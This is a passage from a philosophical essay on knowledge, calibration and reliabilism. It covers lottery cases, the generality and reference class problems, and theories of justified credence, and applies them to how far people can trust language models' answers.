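If courts ruled against Blue Bus in every such case, they would be right 80% of the time, and relying on the eyewitness could give the same record. The difference is that if another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus's share of the traffic would have been the same. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) call this property of the testimony sensitivity, and use it to explain the reluctance to rule on traffic share alone. They argue that sensitivity should matter to the law because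 of incentives, not because courts need knowledge for its own sake. A company that loses every unwitnessed case, however carefully its drivers behave, gains less by making them careful. Smith instead explains the reluctance by arguing that a witness's mistake would need an explanation, while an accident involving one of the less common buses would not.

DNA evidence makes it hard to turn either idea into a general ban on statistics. A match counts against a defendant largely because so few other people would match. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the Court of Appeal in England held that no rule prevents a jury from considering a case that rests solely on the defendant's DNA on an object left at the crime scene. Unlike a company's share of the traffic, a match depends on who left the DNA, but it is persuasive because of the same kind of figure that people distrust in the bus case.

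### Those who accept lottery knowledge or unreliable knowledge

Not everyone agrees that Ann lacks knowledge. John Hawthorne, in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), gives an argument that makes it hard to deny that she knows. A person of modest means seems to know that they will not be able to afford an African safari this year, which implies that they will not win a large lottery prize. If we can extend our knowledge by simple deduction, they can therefore know that their ticket will lose. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny either that people know such ordinary things about their future or that deduction always extends knowledge.

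Hawthorne also appeals to what people can properly assert. It would be odd for Ann to announce that her ticket lost, which suggests that she doesn't know that it did. Christopher Hill and Joshua Schechter (2007) dispute this connection between assertion and knowledge. A listener would assume that Ann had seen the result, so her announcement could be misleading even if she knew it was true.

Accepting lottery knowledge also creates a problem. If Ann can know from the odds that her ticket lost, she can presumably know the same of each of the other 999,998 losing tickets. If she could combine all this knowledge, she would know which ticket had won, which is absurd. Anyone who says Ann knows her ticket lost must therefore hold that a person can know each of many things without knowing that all of them are true together. That is not unreasonable, since small risks of error accumulate, and the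 example of the 1,000 newspaper reports supports the same view.

In *A New Paradigm for Epistemology*, Turri argues that knowledge does not require reliability. A one-year-old falls over more often than not, but some of the child's steps are real achievements. Hockey players miss about 90% of their shots, yet many of their goals come from skill. Turri regards knowledge as the same sort of achievement, so a true belief that comes from an ability could be knowledge even if the ability usually fails. He calls this view abilism.

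He also tested whether ordinary people treat reliability as a requirement for knowledge, in nine experiments with 1,262 participants. In the first, participants read about Alvin, who takes some vision tests and then reads the results. In one version about 90% of his visual beliefs are true, and in another about 10%. Participants rated the claim that Alvin knows this result from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The average was 5.27 for the reliable Alvin and 4.86 for the unreliable one, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the claim gave a different percentage from the one in the results, the average was 2.07. Across the experiments, the share of participants who credited an unreliable believer with knowledge sometimes reached 80 to 90%.

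A reliabilist could reply to the first experiment that participants may have assumed Alvin reads large print well, even if he sees most other things badly. In that case they credited him with a reliable process, different from the one with the 10% figure. The comparison with hockey is also limited, because everyone can see whether the puck went in, but someone who takes an answer on trust usually cannot see whether it is true. A skill that succeeds one time in ten may give knowledge to the person who has it and still be useless as a source for anyone else.

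### Calibrated on every ticket

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and for each ticket Ann assigns a confidence of 0.999999 to the claim that it lost. She is perfectly calibrated on average, because exactly 999,999 of her million answers are right. She is also perfectly calibrated on each ticket, if "probability" means the probability given all the evidence available to her. The model in the earlier example gave 70% to both easy and hard questions, so someone who noticed the difference could correct it, but Ann's evidence shows no such difference between tickets. Her Brier score, about one in a million, is as low as that evidence allows. But if the common verdict is right, she does not know of any ticket that it lost.

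Being calibrated in each case is therefore not sufficient for knowledge. A confidence threshold can't mark where knowledge begins, either. The newspaper reader might reasonably be only 99.99% confident of the football score, because of the occasional misprint, yet that reader knows and Ann does not. Requiring confidence to match the actual outcome doesn't solve the problem. If Nelson is completely certain of his theorem, his confidence and the outcome are both 1, but he reached the theorem through confused reasoning.

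Calibration may not be necessary for knowledge either. In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, who insists that he knows no English history but answers several questions about it correctly. He learned the dates at school but has forgotten doing so. Radford held that Jean knows the answers even though he thinks he is guessing. Many philosophers reply that knowledge requires belief, which Jean seems to lack. If Radford is right, Jean knows the answers despite having far too little confidence in them.

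Whether a confidence is well matched to a question is therefore separate from whether the answer counts as knowledge. Ann's confidence of 0.999999 is the right number for deciding whether to sell her ticket for a penny, even though she doesn't know that the ticket is worthless.

### Do language models know?

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked 105 people whether language models know anything. About half were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said current models do not know anything and 11% said they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% answering no and 34% yes. More people in both groups said models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists.

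Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of knowledge. About half of the computer scientists accepted that a true belief is enough, while about half of the philosophers rejected it. The most popular definition among philosophers, with 62% agreement, requires the belief to arise from intellectual virtue, which roughly means aiming at the truth and reaching it for that reason. Fierro and colleagues illustrate how the choice of definition can matter with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. These beliefs contradict one another, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires true and consistent beliefs. But it could also give correct step-by-step reasons for calling platypuses mammals, so they count it as knowing this under the definition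 that requires a justified true belief.

They also mention that a calibrated model's probability might serve as the justification that turns a belief into knowledge. The lottery is a reason to doubt this, because a calibrated probability of 0.999999 might come from good evidence about this particular question or from a pattern that holds for almost all questions like it, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

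Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that models' reliability gives them something like Sosa's animal knowledge, but denies them reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons why a belief is well founded. Hila also argues that models cannot check their beliefs against the world. This objection is weaker against systems that can search for records, run code or use measuring instruments. *The Polite Liar* sets aside whether models have beliefs and assesses their statements as claims to knowledge, because users treat those statements that way.

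Computational reliabilism is a related theory about the user instead of the model. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it, a person is justified in accepting a program's output for a task if and only if the program is reliable for that task. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends the theory as a way to justify trust in algorithms whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The theory has the same limits as Goldman's. It shows at most that the user is justified, and Ann's reasoning is also reliable for its task.

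Pritchard accepts that generative AI is reliable but denies that trusting it can produce knowledge, because its answers are unsafe. He points to fabricated facts and sources, and to image models that describe one picture correctly but fail on another that looks identical to a human. He thinks these errors show that the models are indifferent to truth. A model gives accurate answers by default because it has learned to imitate competent people, but it can give false ones without warning.

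These errors don't show that every right answer was nearly wrong. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model always gets the 50 easy ones right, so someone could ask it an easy question repeatedly without getting a false answer. Their belief seems safe if it rests on the model's answer to an easy question. But if it rests only on the fact that the model answered, they could easily have asked a hard question and formed a false belief. Pritchard's conclusion is therefore more convincing for users who cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. He does allow that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they check its answers and do not merely trust them.

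Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that models are sometimes right by luck, since their explanations are wrong. In one set of experiments, models recommended changes to how a compiler translates programs into machine instructions, to make the programs run faster. Their explanations matched the measured effects only 41% of the time, but their recommendations succeeded about 72% of the time. In one case, a model attributed a program's slowness to delays in fetching data. Its recommended change sped up the program, but not by reducing those delays. In a second set of experiments, on choosing settings for training other models, the explanations were right 90% of the time, but the actions succeeded only 60% of the time.

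A success with a wrong explanation is not necessarily lucky in the sense that matters for safety. Chacón Sartori suggests that the compiler recommendations worked because the models had learned sound rules of thumb from their training data. If so, the recommendations would probably have worked in similar cases too, as a skilled craftsman's choices do even when the craftsman cannot explain them. The experiments are better evidence that a model's explanation is a poor guide to why its answer is right than that the answer was lucky.

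*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) finds a closer parallel to Gettier's cases in AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. It argues that many of them do not separate what the system has observed from what the model has generated. A generated statement can then be treated as established fact even though its apparent justification has no connection to what would make it true. If the statement happens to be true, the agent is in the same position as Smith, whose evidence was about a Ford but whose belief was true because someone was in Barcelona.

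Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes reliability, a statistic about past or expected accuracy, from answerability, which concerns whether a mismatch with the facts could change what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. Suppose a laboratory report states that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the figure comes from a calibrated instrument, a different amount of lead would have produced a different figure. If a model working only from text wrote 3.2 because such numbers are common in such reports, it would have written the same figure whatever the sample contained. The instrument and the model could have equally good records on typical samples, so to tell them apart, someone would have to change the amount of lead and see whether the reported figure changed with it.

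## Which reliability figure applies to a single question?

Under process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it is usually right. But the process behind any single answer belongs to many kinds, and some can be more reliable than others. In an invented example, a company tests a model on 5,000 medical questions, and the model gets 92% of them right. It gets 81% right on the 400 questions about cardiology and 60% right on the 50 questions about doses of rarely used drugs. Only two questions fall into both groups, and the model answers them correctly. A patient then asks it for the dose of another rarely used heart drug.

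The patient's question fits four descriptions, and the source's reliability is different for each: medicine (92%), cardiology (81%), rare drug doses (60%), and doses of rare heart drugs (100%). All four figures are correct counts. If a source has to be right 75% of the time to count as reliable, the patient is justified in believing the answer under every description except "rare drug doses". The choice of description also affects per-question calibration, when that is defined relative to a chosen set of the question's features.

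### The generality problem

Goldman recognised this difficulty from the start, and Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) made it one of the best-known objections to the theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple nearby. The exact sequence of events in her eyes and brain happened once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one. But Smith's process belongs to several types, including vision, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). The last type is generally unreliable, because most solid obstructions aren't transparent.

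A reliabilist could choose a type that is too narrow or too broad. A type that covers only one belief is 100% reliable if that belief is true and 0% reliable if it is false. A type that is too broad groups justified beliefs with unjustified ones. For example, a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must pick types by a general principle, not case by case. The reliability of those types must plausibly match how justified the beliefs are. And it must not bring in another theory of justification, for instance by sorting beliefs by whether their evidence is good or bad. They compare a reliabilist who speaks of "the relevant type" without a principle for picking it to someone who explains horse races by saying that the suitable type of horse wins.

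They find no such principle in common sense, science or context. Common sense and science both supply too many types for each belief. Within science, for example, psychology, biology and chemistry all classify the same event in the brain. William Alston suggested using the most specific psychological type, which includes only processes with the same causally active features from start to finish. Such processes always end in the same belief, so if that belief is a mathematical truth, the type is perfectly reliable. Nelson would then be justified in believing his theorem, even though his proof is confused.

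Ordinary beliefs also cause trouble for Alston's suggestion. Jones thinks nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. As it happens, only elms have leaves that look exactly like that, so Jones's highly specific process is always right. By this measure, a botanist who recognises the leaf is no more reliable than Jones.

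Mark Heller proposed that the context in which people call a belief justified determines the relevant type of process. This works if someone has just listed three ways of starting an old car and then calls one of them reliable. Conee and Feldman reply that people who say "Smith knows that there is a maple tree nearby" usually have no particular type in mind, and when they do, they can be wrong about how the belief was formed. Jones might think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, when Smith recognised its song. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

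### The reference class problem

John Venn discussed the same difficulty in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the reference class problem. To give a single event a probability, one counts how often such events happen in some class of cases, but the event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. That is why Sam's risk of dying in Dawid's example depended on which people he was compared with.

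The generality problem has the same form, with a belief as the event, its truth as the outcome, and a type of process as the reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On his view, "81%, given that the question is about cardiology" is complete, and so is "60%, given that it is about a rare drug dose", but it is a mistake to ask for the model's chance of being right on the patient's question without specifying a condition. The patient still has several correct conditional figures and no rule for choosing one.

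Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives a reason to prefer narrower classes. On questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, a confidence of 92% scores 0.34 on average, while a confidence of 60% scores 0.24. But narrower classes also hold fewer cases. With 50 test questions, the 60% figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The 100% figure for rare heart drugs comes from only two questions, so it provides almost no information about the model's accuracy on that topic and is much less trustworthy than the 60%.

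Two classes can also overlap without either containing the other, as cardiology and rare doses do here. Even if the 81% and 60% figures were exact, the true rate in the overlap could be almost anything. Reichenbach thought no formal rule could settle such a case, and that one had to collect more data on the overlap.

### A statistical rule, and why it fails

In 2004 James Beebe proposed a rule for choosing a type. First, all the processes in the type must solve the same information-processing problem, use the same procedure, and run on the same cognitive architecture. This rules out a type as mixed as "vision", but not one with an irrelevant detail added, such as "on Wednesdays". The second step is statistical. A feature F is relevant to a type T if it changes the share of true beliefs:

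P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

A type is homogeneous if no feature divides it into parts with different shares of true beliefs. Beebe takes the relevant type to be the broadest homogeneous type that contains the belief.

In the medical example, the class of medical questions is not homogeneous, because the model does worse on cardiology and on rare doses. We would keep dividing the class until further details, such as the day of the week, made no difference to the model's accuracy.

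Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the dividing cannot stop where Beebe wants it to. Suppose we have reached a type in which 55% of the answers are right. We can still divide it into the right answers, with a rate of 100%, and the wrong ones, with a rate of 0%, so the type was not homogeneous. The same division works on any type with a rate between 0% and 100%. Any type the rule selects must therefore have a rate of 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false. So the rule either gives no verdict or counts a belief as reliably formed whenever it is true, in which case wishful thinking that happens to be right counts as justified.

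Dutant and Olsson also test ways of making the rule coarser. One counts a feature as relevant only if it moves the rate across the threshold for reliability. But if a type falls below a threshold of 75% and contains any right answers, separating those answers raises their rate to 100%, so a right answer still cannot belong to an unreliable type. Another ignores features that change the rate by less than some margin, say 20 points. In the type with a 55% rate, separating the right answers from the wrong ones raises the rate by 45 points for the right answers and lowers it by 55 for the wrong ones. Whatever the type's rate, one of these changes is at least 50 points, so no margin below 50 avoids the problem.

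A third repair comes from Wesley Salmon's 1971 solution to the reference class problem, which Beebe took as a model. Salmon allowed only divisions that one can make without referring to the outcome. If the outcome is drawing a red ball from an urn, "every third draw" and "every draw made with the left hand" are allowed, but "every draw of a red ball" is not. Beebe left out this restriction, which blocks the proof because separating right answers from wrong ones requires referring to whether they are right.

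Dutant and Olsson then give a different counterexample, in which Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a bad method, but it is usually right in places with many maples. The repaired rule includes "near maple trees" because that feature is relevant and doesn't specify whether Smith's belief is true. Her belief might then count as reliably formed, although most people would call it unjustified. They conclude that the rule gives the probability that a belief is true in its particular circumstances, and that justification does not depend on that probability.

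This is a serious objection to Beebe's theory of justification, but it matters less for the reference class problem. Suppose a model answers "5 mg" whenever someone asks for the dose of a heart drug, and the patient's drug belongs to a family in which nearly every dose is 5 mg. The model's method is poor, but anyone who knows about the family should be confident in the answer. The two problems have the same form but can require different classes, because a class that helps predict whether an answer is right may be unsuitable for judging how the model reached it.

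Dutant and Olsson's last objection is that there may be more than one broadest homogeneous type. Suppose a model is always right unless a question is both about a rare drug and about a dose, and someone asks about the side effects of a common drug. "Questions about common drugs" and "questions not about doses" are both homogeneous, and neither contains the other. Unless the rule allows classes joined by "or", it doesn't determine which one to use. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a number, because both classes give the same figure, provided that their overlap counts as a permitted division of each. The question belongs to both classes, so they do overlap, and if each is homogeneous, its rate must equal the rate in the overlap.

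*A new statistical solution to the generality problem* (2018) accepts that Dutant and Olsson refuted Beebe's rule and proposes a replacement. A critic has since objected that the new rule either makes types far too narrow or leaves it unclear which beliefs are justified.

### Agreeing on a type, or sharing the problem

Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, looks for the answer in psychology. In 1976 Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues reported that people prefer categories of medium breadth. Shown a kitchen chair, people usually call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair. Rosch's explanation was that "chair" is the broadest category from which we can infer much about the object, such as that it has legs and a seat and that one can sit on it. People listed no shared attributes for furniture, and none for kitchen chairs beyond those of chairs.

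Olsson suggests that people largely agree on how to classify ways of forming beliefs. "Seeing" is more informative than "perceiving" because it implies that the object is fairly close, that nothing blocks the view, and that the belief is probably true. If Wilma stands in front of a tree in broad daylight, nearly everyone will say that she sees a tree and agree that this is a reliable way to form a belief. If so, the other possible types that Conee and Feldman list would not be a problem in practice.

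Olsson proposes an experiment to test this. Two groups would watch about twenty film clips of people forming beliefs. One group would judge whether each belief was justified, and the other whether the person acquired it in a reliable way. On his reading, Conee and Feldman predict that members of the second group will disagree with each other, because nobody has told them which type to consider. Olsson predicts that people within each group will mostly agree, and that the two groups' verdicts will match. He knew of experiments on how people classify other events, but none on how they classify the forming of beliefs.

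If Olsson is right, reliabilism may fit the everyday concept of justification well, but the category people ordinarily put a question in may still be a poor guide to how reliable a model's answer is. Most people would probably say the patient is asking a chatbot a medical question, which suggests the 92% figure. But on questions about rare doses, 92% confidence would be 32 points too high, no matter how many people agreed on that description.

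Another reply is that other theories face the generality problem too. Juan Comesaña argued in 2006 that an analogous problem arises for evidentialism, Conee and Feldman's own theory, on which justification depends on a person's evidence. Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that every plausible theory faces the problem, since it has to allow that people can be justified in believing something because they know they reached it in a reliable way. They then need to know which of the many descriptions of that way matters. Someone who trusts a chatbot because of its test results is in this position, whether or not reliabilism is true. Bishop's argument makes the problem a weaker reason to prefer evidentialism, but it doesn't help the patient choose a figure.

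Mark Wunderlich suggested in 2003 that we need not choose a single figure. As Dutant and Olsson describe his theory, a belief has a list of reliability figures, one for each type it belongs to. The patient's list would include 92%, 81% and 60%. This loses no information, but a patient deciding whether to believe the answer still needs a way to weigh the figures.

### Hu's argument about what a score means

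The same issue arises in debates about fairness, where calibration within groups is a popular requirement for risk scores. Its defenders often say that a score then "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that calibration within some of them does not establish what a score means for a particular person.

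Hu imagines a risk score that is calibrated by race, by age, and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily is a white, 20-year-old woman with a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% risk. Hu gives the share of people with the outcome for each combination of race, age and sex. If the combinations are equally common, the rates for people like Emily are as follows:

| People with a score of 8 who are | Share with the outcome |
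|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| 20 years old | 80% |
| White and 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White and female | 65% |
| White, female and 20 | 70% |

Calibration by race and age suggests that Emily's risk is 80%, but three other true descriptions of her give lower figures. Adding details can raise or lower the estimate. The estimate for a white person falls from 80% to 65% when we add that she is female, then rises to 70% when we add that she is 20.

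Hu also makes the stronger claim that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. A predictor that makes mistakes is not calibrated on the cases it got wrong, such as the 20 rare-dose questions that the medical model answered incorrectly. Matta and colleagues make a similar point about keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong.

Dutant and Olsson used this division against Beebe, and Salmon's restriction applies to it too, because nobody can pick out the people a predictor is wrong about until the outcomes are known. If we count only groups that someone could pick out in advance, a forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated, in the long run, on every such group of tosses, such as every third toss or every toss that follows two heads. Yet the forecaster cannot say how any toss will land, so Hu's stronger claim is false under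 this restriction.

A group can be definable in advance even if nobody can find it. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and always gets the same 20 rare-dose questions wrong. A list of their exact wordings defines the group without referring to whether the answers are right. Salmon's restriction, read literally, allows this list, and Hu's argument then succeeds. It fails only if the person choosing the group must also be able to tell which questions belong on the list. Which groups count as recognisable therefore depends on what someone knows or can work out, and a better-informed person may recognise more of them. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly points out that, with finite data and computation, nobody can find or verify a class that meets a requirement covering every possible way of dividing the data.

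Emily's case still applies under the restriction, because her race, age and sex are all known beforehand. Hu's main conclusion also still holds, that calibration within some groups does not determine what a score means for a person who also belongs to others. Part of the problem in Emily's case can be fixed, since a score of 70% for people who are white, female and 20 would match the rate for the fullest description in the table. Multicalibration extends this fix. Hu replies that it helps only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference class problem, because an imperfect predictor will still be miscalibrated on some groups. This objection is good if it refers to recognisable groups that the designers left out, such as people with a certain disability, but weak if it refers to groups that nobody could recognise.

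She adds that the "same meaning" argument for calibration is self-defeating. To know that calibration within a group reveals what Emily's score means, we must know that the group is the right reference class for her. But if we had a general method for finding the right class, we could look up its rate and would not need the score. This is slightly overstated, because a hospital could check a model's confidence once on many groups of questions, and a doctor without the hospital's data could then use that confidence. The doctor would still be relying on the hospital's choice of groups.

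### Is it really a problem?

Höltgen denies that the reference class problem is a problem. On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which describes the situation with most facts left out and then turns that description into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate among such women. Höltgen thinks she was right to call this her own risk, provided she understood that another method could have given her a different figure.

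Even the odds at a roulette table depend on a method. They assume that nobody can predict where the ball will land, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted it better than chance. Choosing a reference class doesn't always settle the probability either, because two mortality tables can give different rates for people of the same age and sex. If no event has a single true probability, then no reference class is the right one. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and Höltgen advises choosing one that we expect to be calibrated on the sets that matter to us.

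This partly answers the question in the medical example. A company that wants to know how many medical answers will be wrong can use 92%, while a pharmacist who asks only about rare doses should use 60%. A method that gives 60% to rare-dose questions and 92.3% to all others can serve both, as separate figures for easy and hard questions did in the earlier example. So someone who accepts Höltgen's view still has a reason to prefer the narrower figure, even if they don't believe it is the true probability for any question.

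The reason weakens when we add cardiology. A method that is calibrated on every combination of the two features must give 100% confidence to answers about rare heart drugs, because the model got both of those test questions right. Two answers are too few to justify that much confidence. We would have to estimate the rate from other questions, and we can't tell from the test results whether the most similar ones are about the heart or about rare doses.

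Höltgen also admits that his account offers less to someone who makes only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, because we can't assume that predictions will be calibrated on so small a set. He thinks a method's good past calibration still gives some reason, though perhaps a weak one, to trust it on a single prediction. But the method that gives 92% to every medical question has an excellent record on medical questions as a whole and a poor one on rare doses, so the patient must still decide which record to use.

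## When is a degree of confidence in a single case justified?

The patient who asks about the rare heart drug has several accuracy figures for the model but needs a single degree of confidence in its answer. The patient wants that confidence to match the evidence for the answer, which is one sense of calibration per question. Process reliabilism needs some reworking before it can provide this number. Under this theory, a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true, but a confidence of 0.7 is neither true nor false.

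Tang shows in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that whether a credence is justified depends on its number, not only on whether the proposition is true. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in some city, and someone who knows this gives rain a credence of 0.51 every morning for a month. If it happens to rain every day that month, the proposition is true every time, but 0.51 was still much too low.

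### Ramsey's rule

In an essay published posthumously in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed judging habits of belief before judging individual opinions. One of his examples is the habit of concluding that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. He judged a habit by how close the degree of belief it produces is to the actual proportion, and an opinion by the habit that produced it.

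Under this rule, whether a single credence is correct depends entirely on the frequency in a class of cases. If 70% of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, a credence of 0.7 that a particular one is unwholesome is correct even if it turns out to be harmless.

The outcome of a single case cannot show whether a degree of confidence was justified. *What is justified credence?* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives an example in which Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about nine in ten days that follow a day like today are sunny, while Halim just really likes the sun. Only Aafira's credence seems justified, but both credences will be equally accurate whatever the weather, because they assign the same number to the same event.

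### Dunn's case for calibration

In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn turns Ramsey's rule into a theory of reliability. He first rejects a measure that may seem more natural, namely how close a process's credences are to 1 for true propositions and to 0 for false ones.

Plain distance is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Among propositions that are true 70% of the time, a credence of 0.7 is 0.42 away from the truth on average, but a credence of 1 is only 0.30 away. Someone who wanted to be reliable by this measure would therefore become certain of all of them. The Brier score instead rewards stating the true probability, but Dunn argues that it is still the wrong measure.

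He compares three ways of identifying birds. The first responds to a blue patch in a tree with a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay, and there is one 95% of the time. The second responds to a red patch with a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal, and it is right only 70% of the time because a red patch can also be berries. The third is an overcautious version of the first that responds to the same blue patches with a credence of only 0.6 that there is a blue jay.

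| Process | Credence | How often true | Average Brier score | Squared gap between credence and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Cardinal | 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Overcautious blue jay | 0.60 | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

Lower scores are better, so the Brier score ranks the overcautious process above the cardinal process. Dunn thinks this ranking is backwards, because nobody who sees only a red patch could improve on 0.7, whereas the overcautious birdwatcher could do better just by raising their confidence. The cardinal process scores badly only because red patches are poor evidence.

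He takes reliability to be the match between a process's confidence and how often its beliefs are true. On his diagnosis, a process that produces only full beliefs becomes more reliable whenever more of them are true, but one that produces credences can be perfectly reliable while its credences stay far from the truth.

Dunn measures this match with the calibration term from Murphy's formula, which is the average squared gap between credence and frequency. He computes it over the credences the process has produced together with those it would produce in nearby circumstances.

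Dunn adds these because a good record can be due to luck. Suppose a professor lies to every odd-numbered student who asks a question and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything she has learned from him is true, but her way of forming beliefs isn't reliable. Dunn keeps the world's regular patterns fixed, such as the professor's alternation, and lets accidents vary, such as Jane's place in the queue.

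Dunn's theory helps with an objection that led Goldman to reject a calibration theory in 1986. If 70% of the propositions that Lisa has considered are true, she could give every one of them a credence of 0.7 and be perfectly calibrated, yet she hardly seems perfectly reliable. Dunn replies that she counts as reliable if the 70% is stable, but not if it is a coincidence, because then it will not persist in nearby cases. The rule of giving 70% confidence to easy and hard questions alike would therefore be perfectly reliable on his theory, provided the even mix of questions is not a coincidence.

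### What Dunn concedes

Suppose 100 patients have swollen fingers, and 70 of the fingers are broken. Of the 50 patients with little pain, 25 have a broken finger, and of the 50 with severe pain, 45 do. One process uses only swelling and assigns every patient a credence of 0.7 that the finger is broken. Another also uses pain, and assigns 0.5 to patients with little pain and 0.9 to those with severe pain. If all these proportions are stable, both processes are perfectly reliable on Dunn's measure, although any doctor would choose the second.

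He accepts this result and says the second process has a different virtue, roughly the ability to discriminate between cases. The rest of the Brier score measures this ability, and it is 0.21 for swelling alone and 0.17 for swelling with pain.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient in severe pain and could use either of two perfectly reliable processes, one giving a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.9. Reliability alone cannot settle which credence to have about this patient. Dunn finds it plausible that 0.9 is more justified because the process behind it uses more of the evidence, but he takes no firm stand and leaves the matter to a fuller theory of justification.

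### Tying a credence to its evidence

Tang makes that evidence part of the theory. His main objection to calibration uses the example of a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days and gives rain a 20% chance every morning, regardless of the latest weather data. The forecaster is calibrated, but a credence of 0.2 is not justified on a morning when the data are strong evidence of rain.

He also considers a theory that requires each credence to match the objective chance of its proposition, and so needs no record of similar propositions. Suppose Jack knowingly tells the truth 60% of the time and knowingly lies the rest, and everything he talks about has an objective chance of 0 or 1. If we know nothing else about these matters, a credence of 0.6 in each of his claims seems justified, though it is far from the chance of any of them. The same would hold for a model's answers to factual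 questions, where the truth is already fixed.

On Tang's own account, a justified credence must rest on some ground, such as an experience or a memory, and must be close to the objective probability that the proposition is true given that ground. The person must also have no fuller ground that would give a clearly different probability. For example, someone who seems to see an elephant can justifiably be very confident that there is one. But if they also remember taking a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants, their high credence is unjustified, even if they ignore the memory.

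Even a coin that someone tosses only once can justify a credence of 0.5, so the probability here is a frequency over hypothetical cases. Evidence from the single case therefore justifies a degree of confidence whose value comes from a class of cases.

Choosing that class brings back the generality problem. In Tang's example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives the claim a credence of 0.9. The relevant class cannot contain only this claim, because the frequency of true claims in it would be 0 or 1. Following William Alston, Tang defines the class by the psychological mechanism that produced her credence. If that mechanism responds to anything her biology teacher says about Darwin, the class contains all such statements, and her credence is justified if about 90% of them are true. Her father's statements don't count, because a different mechanism handles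 them. This approach assumes that a definite mechanism produces every credence, and Tang admits that he has no full solution to the generality problem.

The account gives the patient a clearer answer than calibration does. A credence of 0.92 may be justified while the patient knows only the model's overall record on medical questions, but not after they learn that it is right only 60% of the time on rare doses. Once they also know that the drug is for the heart, the justified credence is the model's true accuracy on rare heart drugs, which nobody has measured well. The patient could therefore have an unjustified credence and have no way to find out.

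### Why matching a frequency matters

Pettigrew argues that Dunn and Tang have in effect described the same theory. Suppose we define a process by the ground it starts from, the proposition it concerns and the credence it produces. Such a process produces only one credence, so it is calibrated if that credence matches how often the proposition is true in nearby cases where the person has the ground. This frequency is roughly what Tang means by the objective probability given the ground.

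To reach this agreement, Pettigrew first revises Tang's condition about fuller grounds. Suppose two people know that a die is fair and, on that basis, each has a credence of 0.5 that it landed on an even number. One then hears in separate remarks that the number is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. The other hears in a single remark that it is 2 or 3. They now have the same total evidence, which makes an even number 50% likely. But the first person also has the ground "less than 4", which makes an even number only 33% likely, so Tang's condition counts the first person's credence as unjustified and the second's as justified.

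Pettigrew sees no good reason for the difference, and instead asks separately whether a credence fits the ground the person actually used and whether it fits all their evidence. The doctor who considers only the swelling and gives 0.7 to a patient in severe pain has a credence that fits the ground she used but not all her evidence.

The theories agree less than they appear to. Read literally, Pettigrew's process always concerns the same proposition, so it would justify Nelson's certainty about his theorem, as Alston's most specific type did. Tang avoids this by including other propositions in the class, but he then has to say which ones.

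Pettigrew's main objection to both earlier theories is that neither explains why most of us would rather have justified credences than unjustified ones. A credence could match many quantities without anyone caring, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who hold any opinion on the matter, so the theories need to explain why matching the frequency of truth matters.

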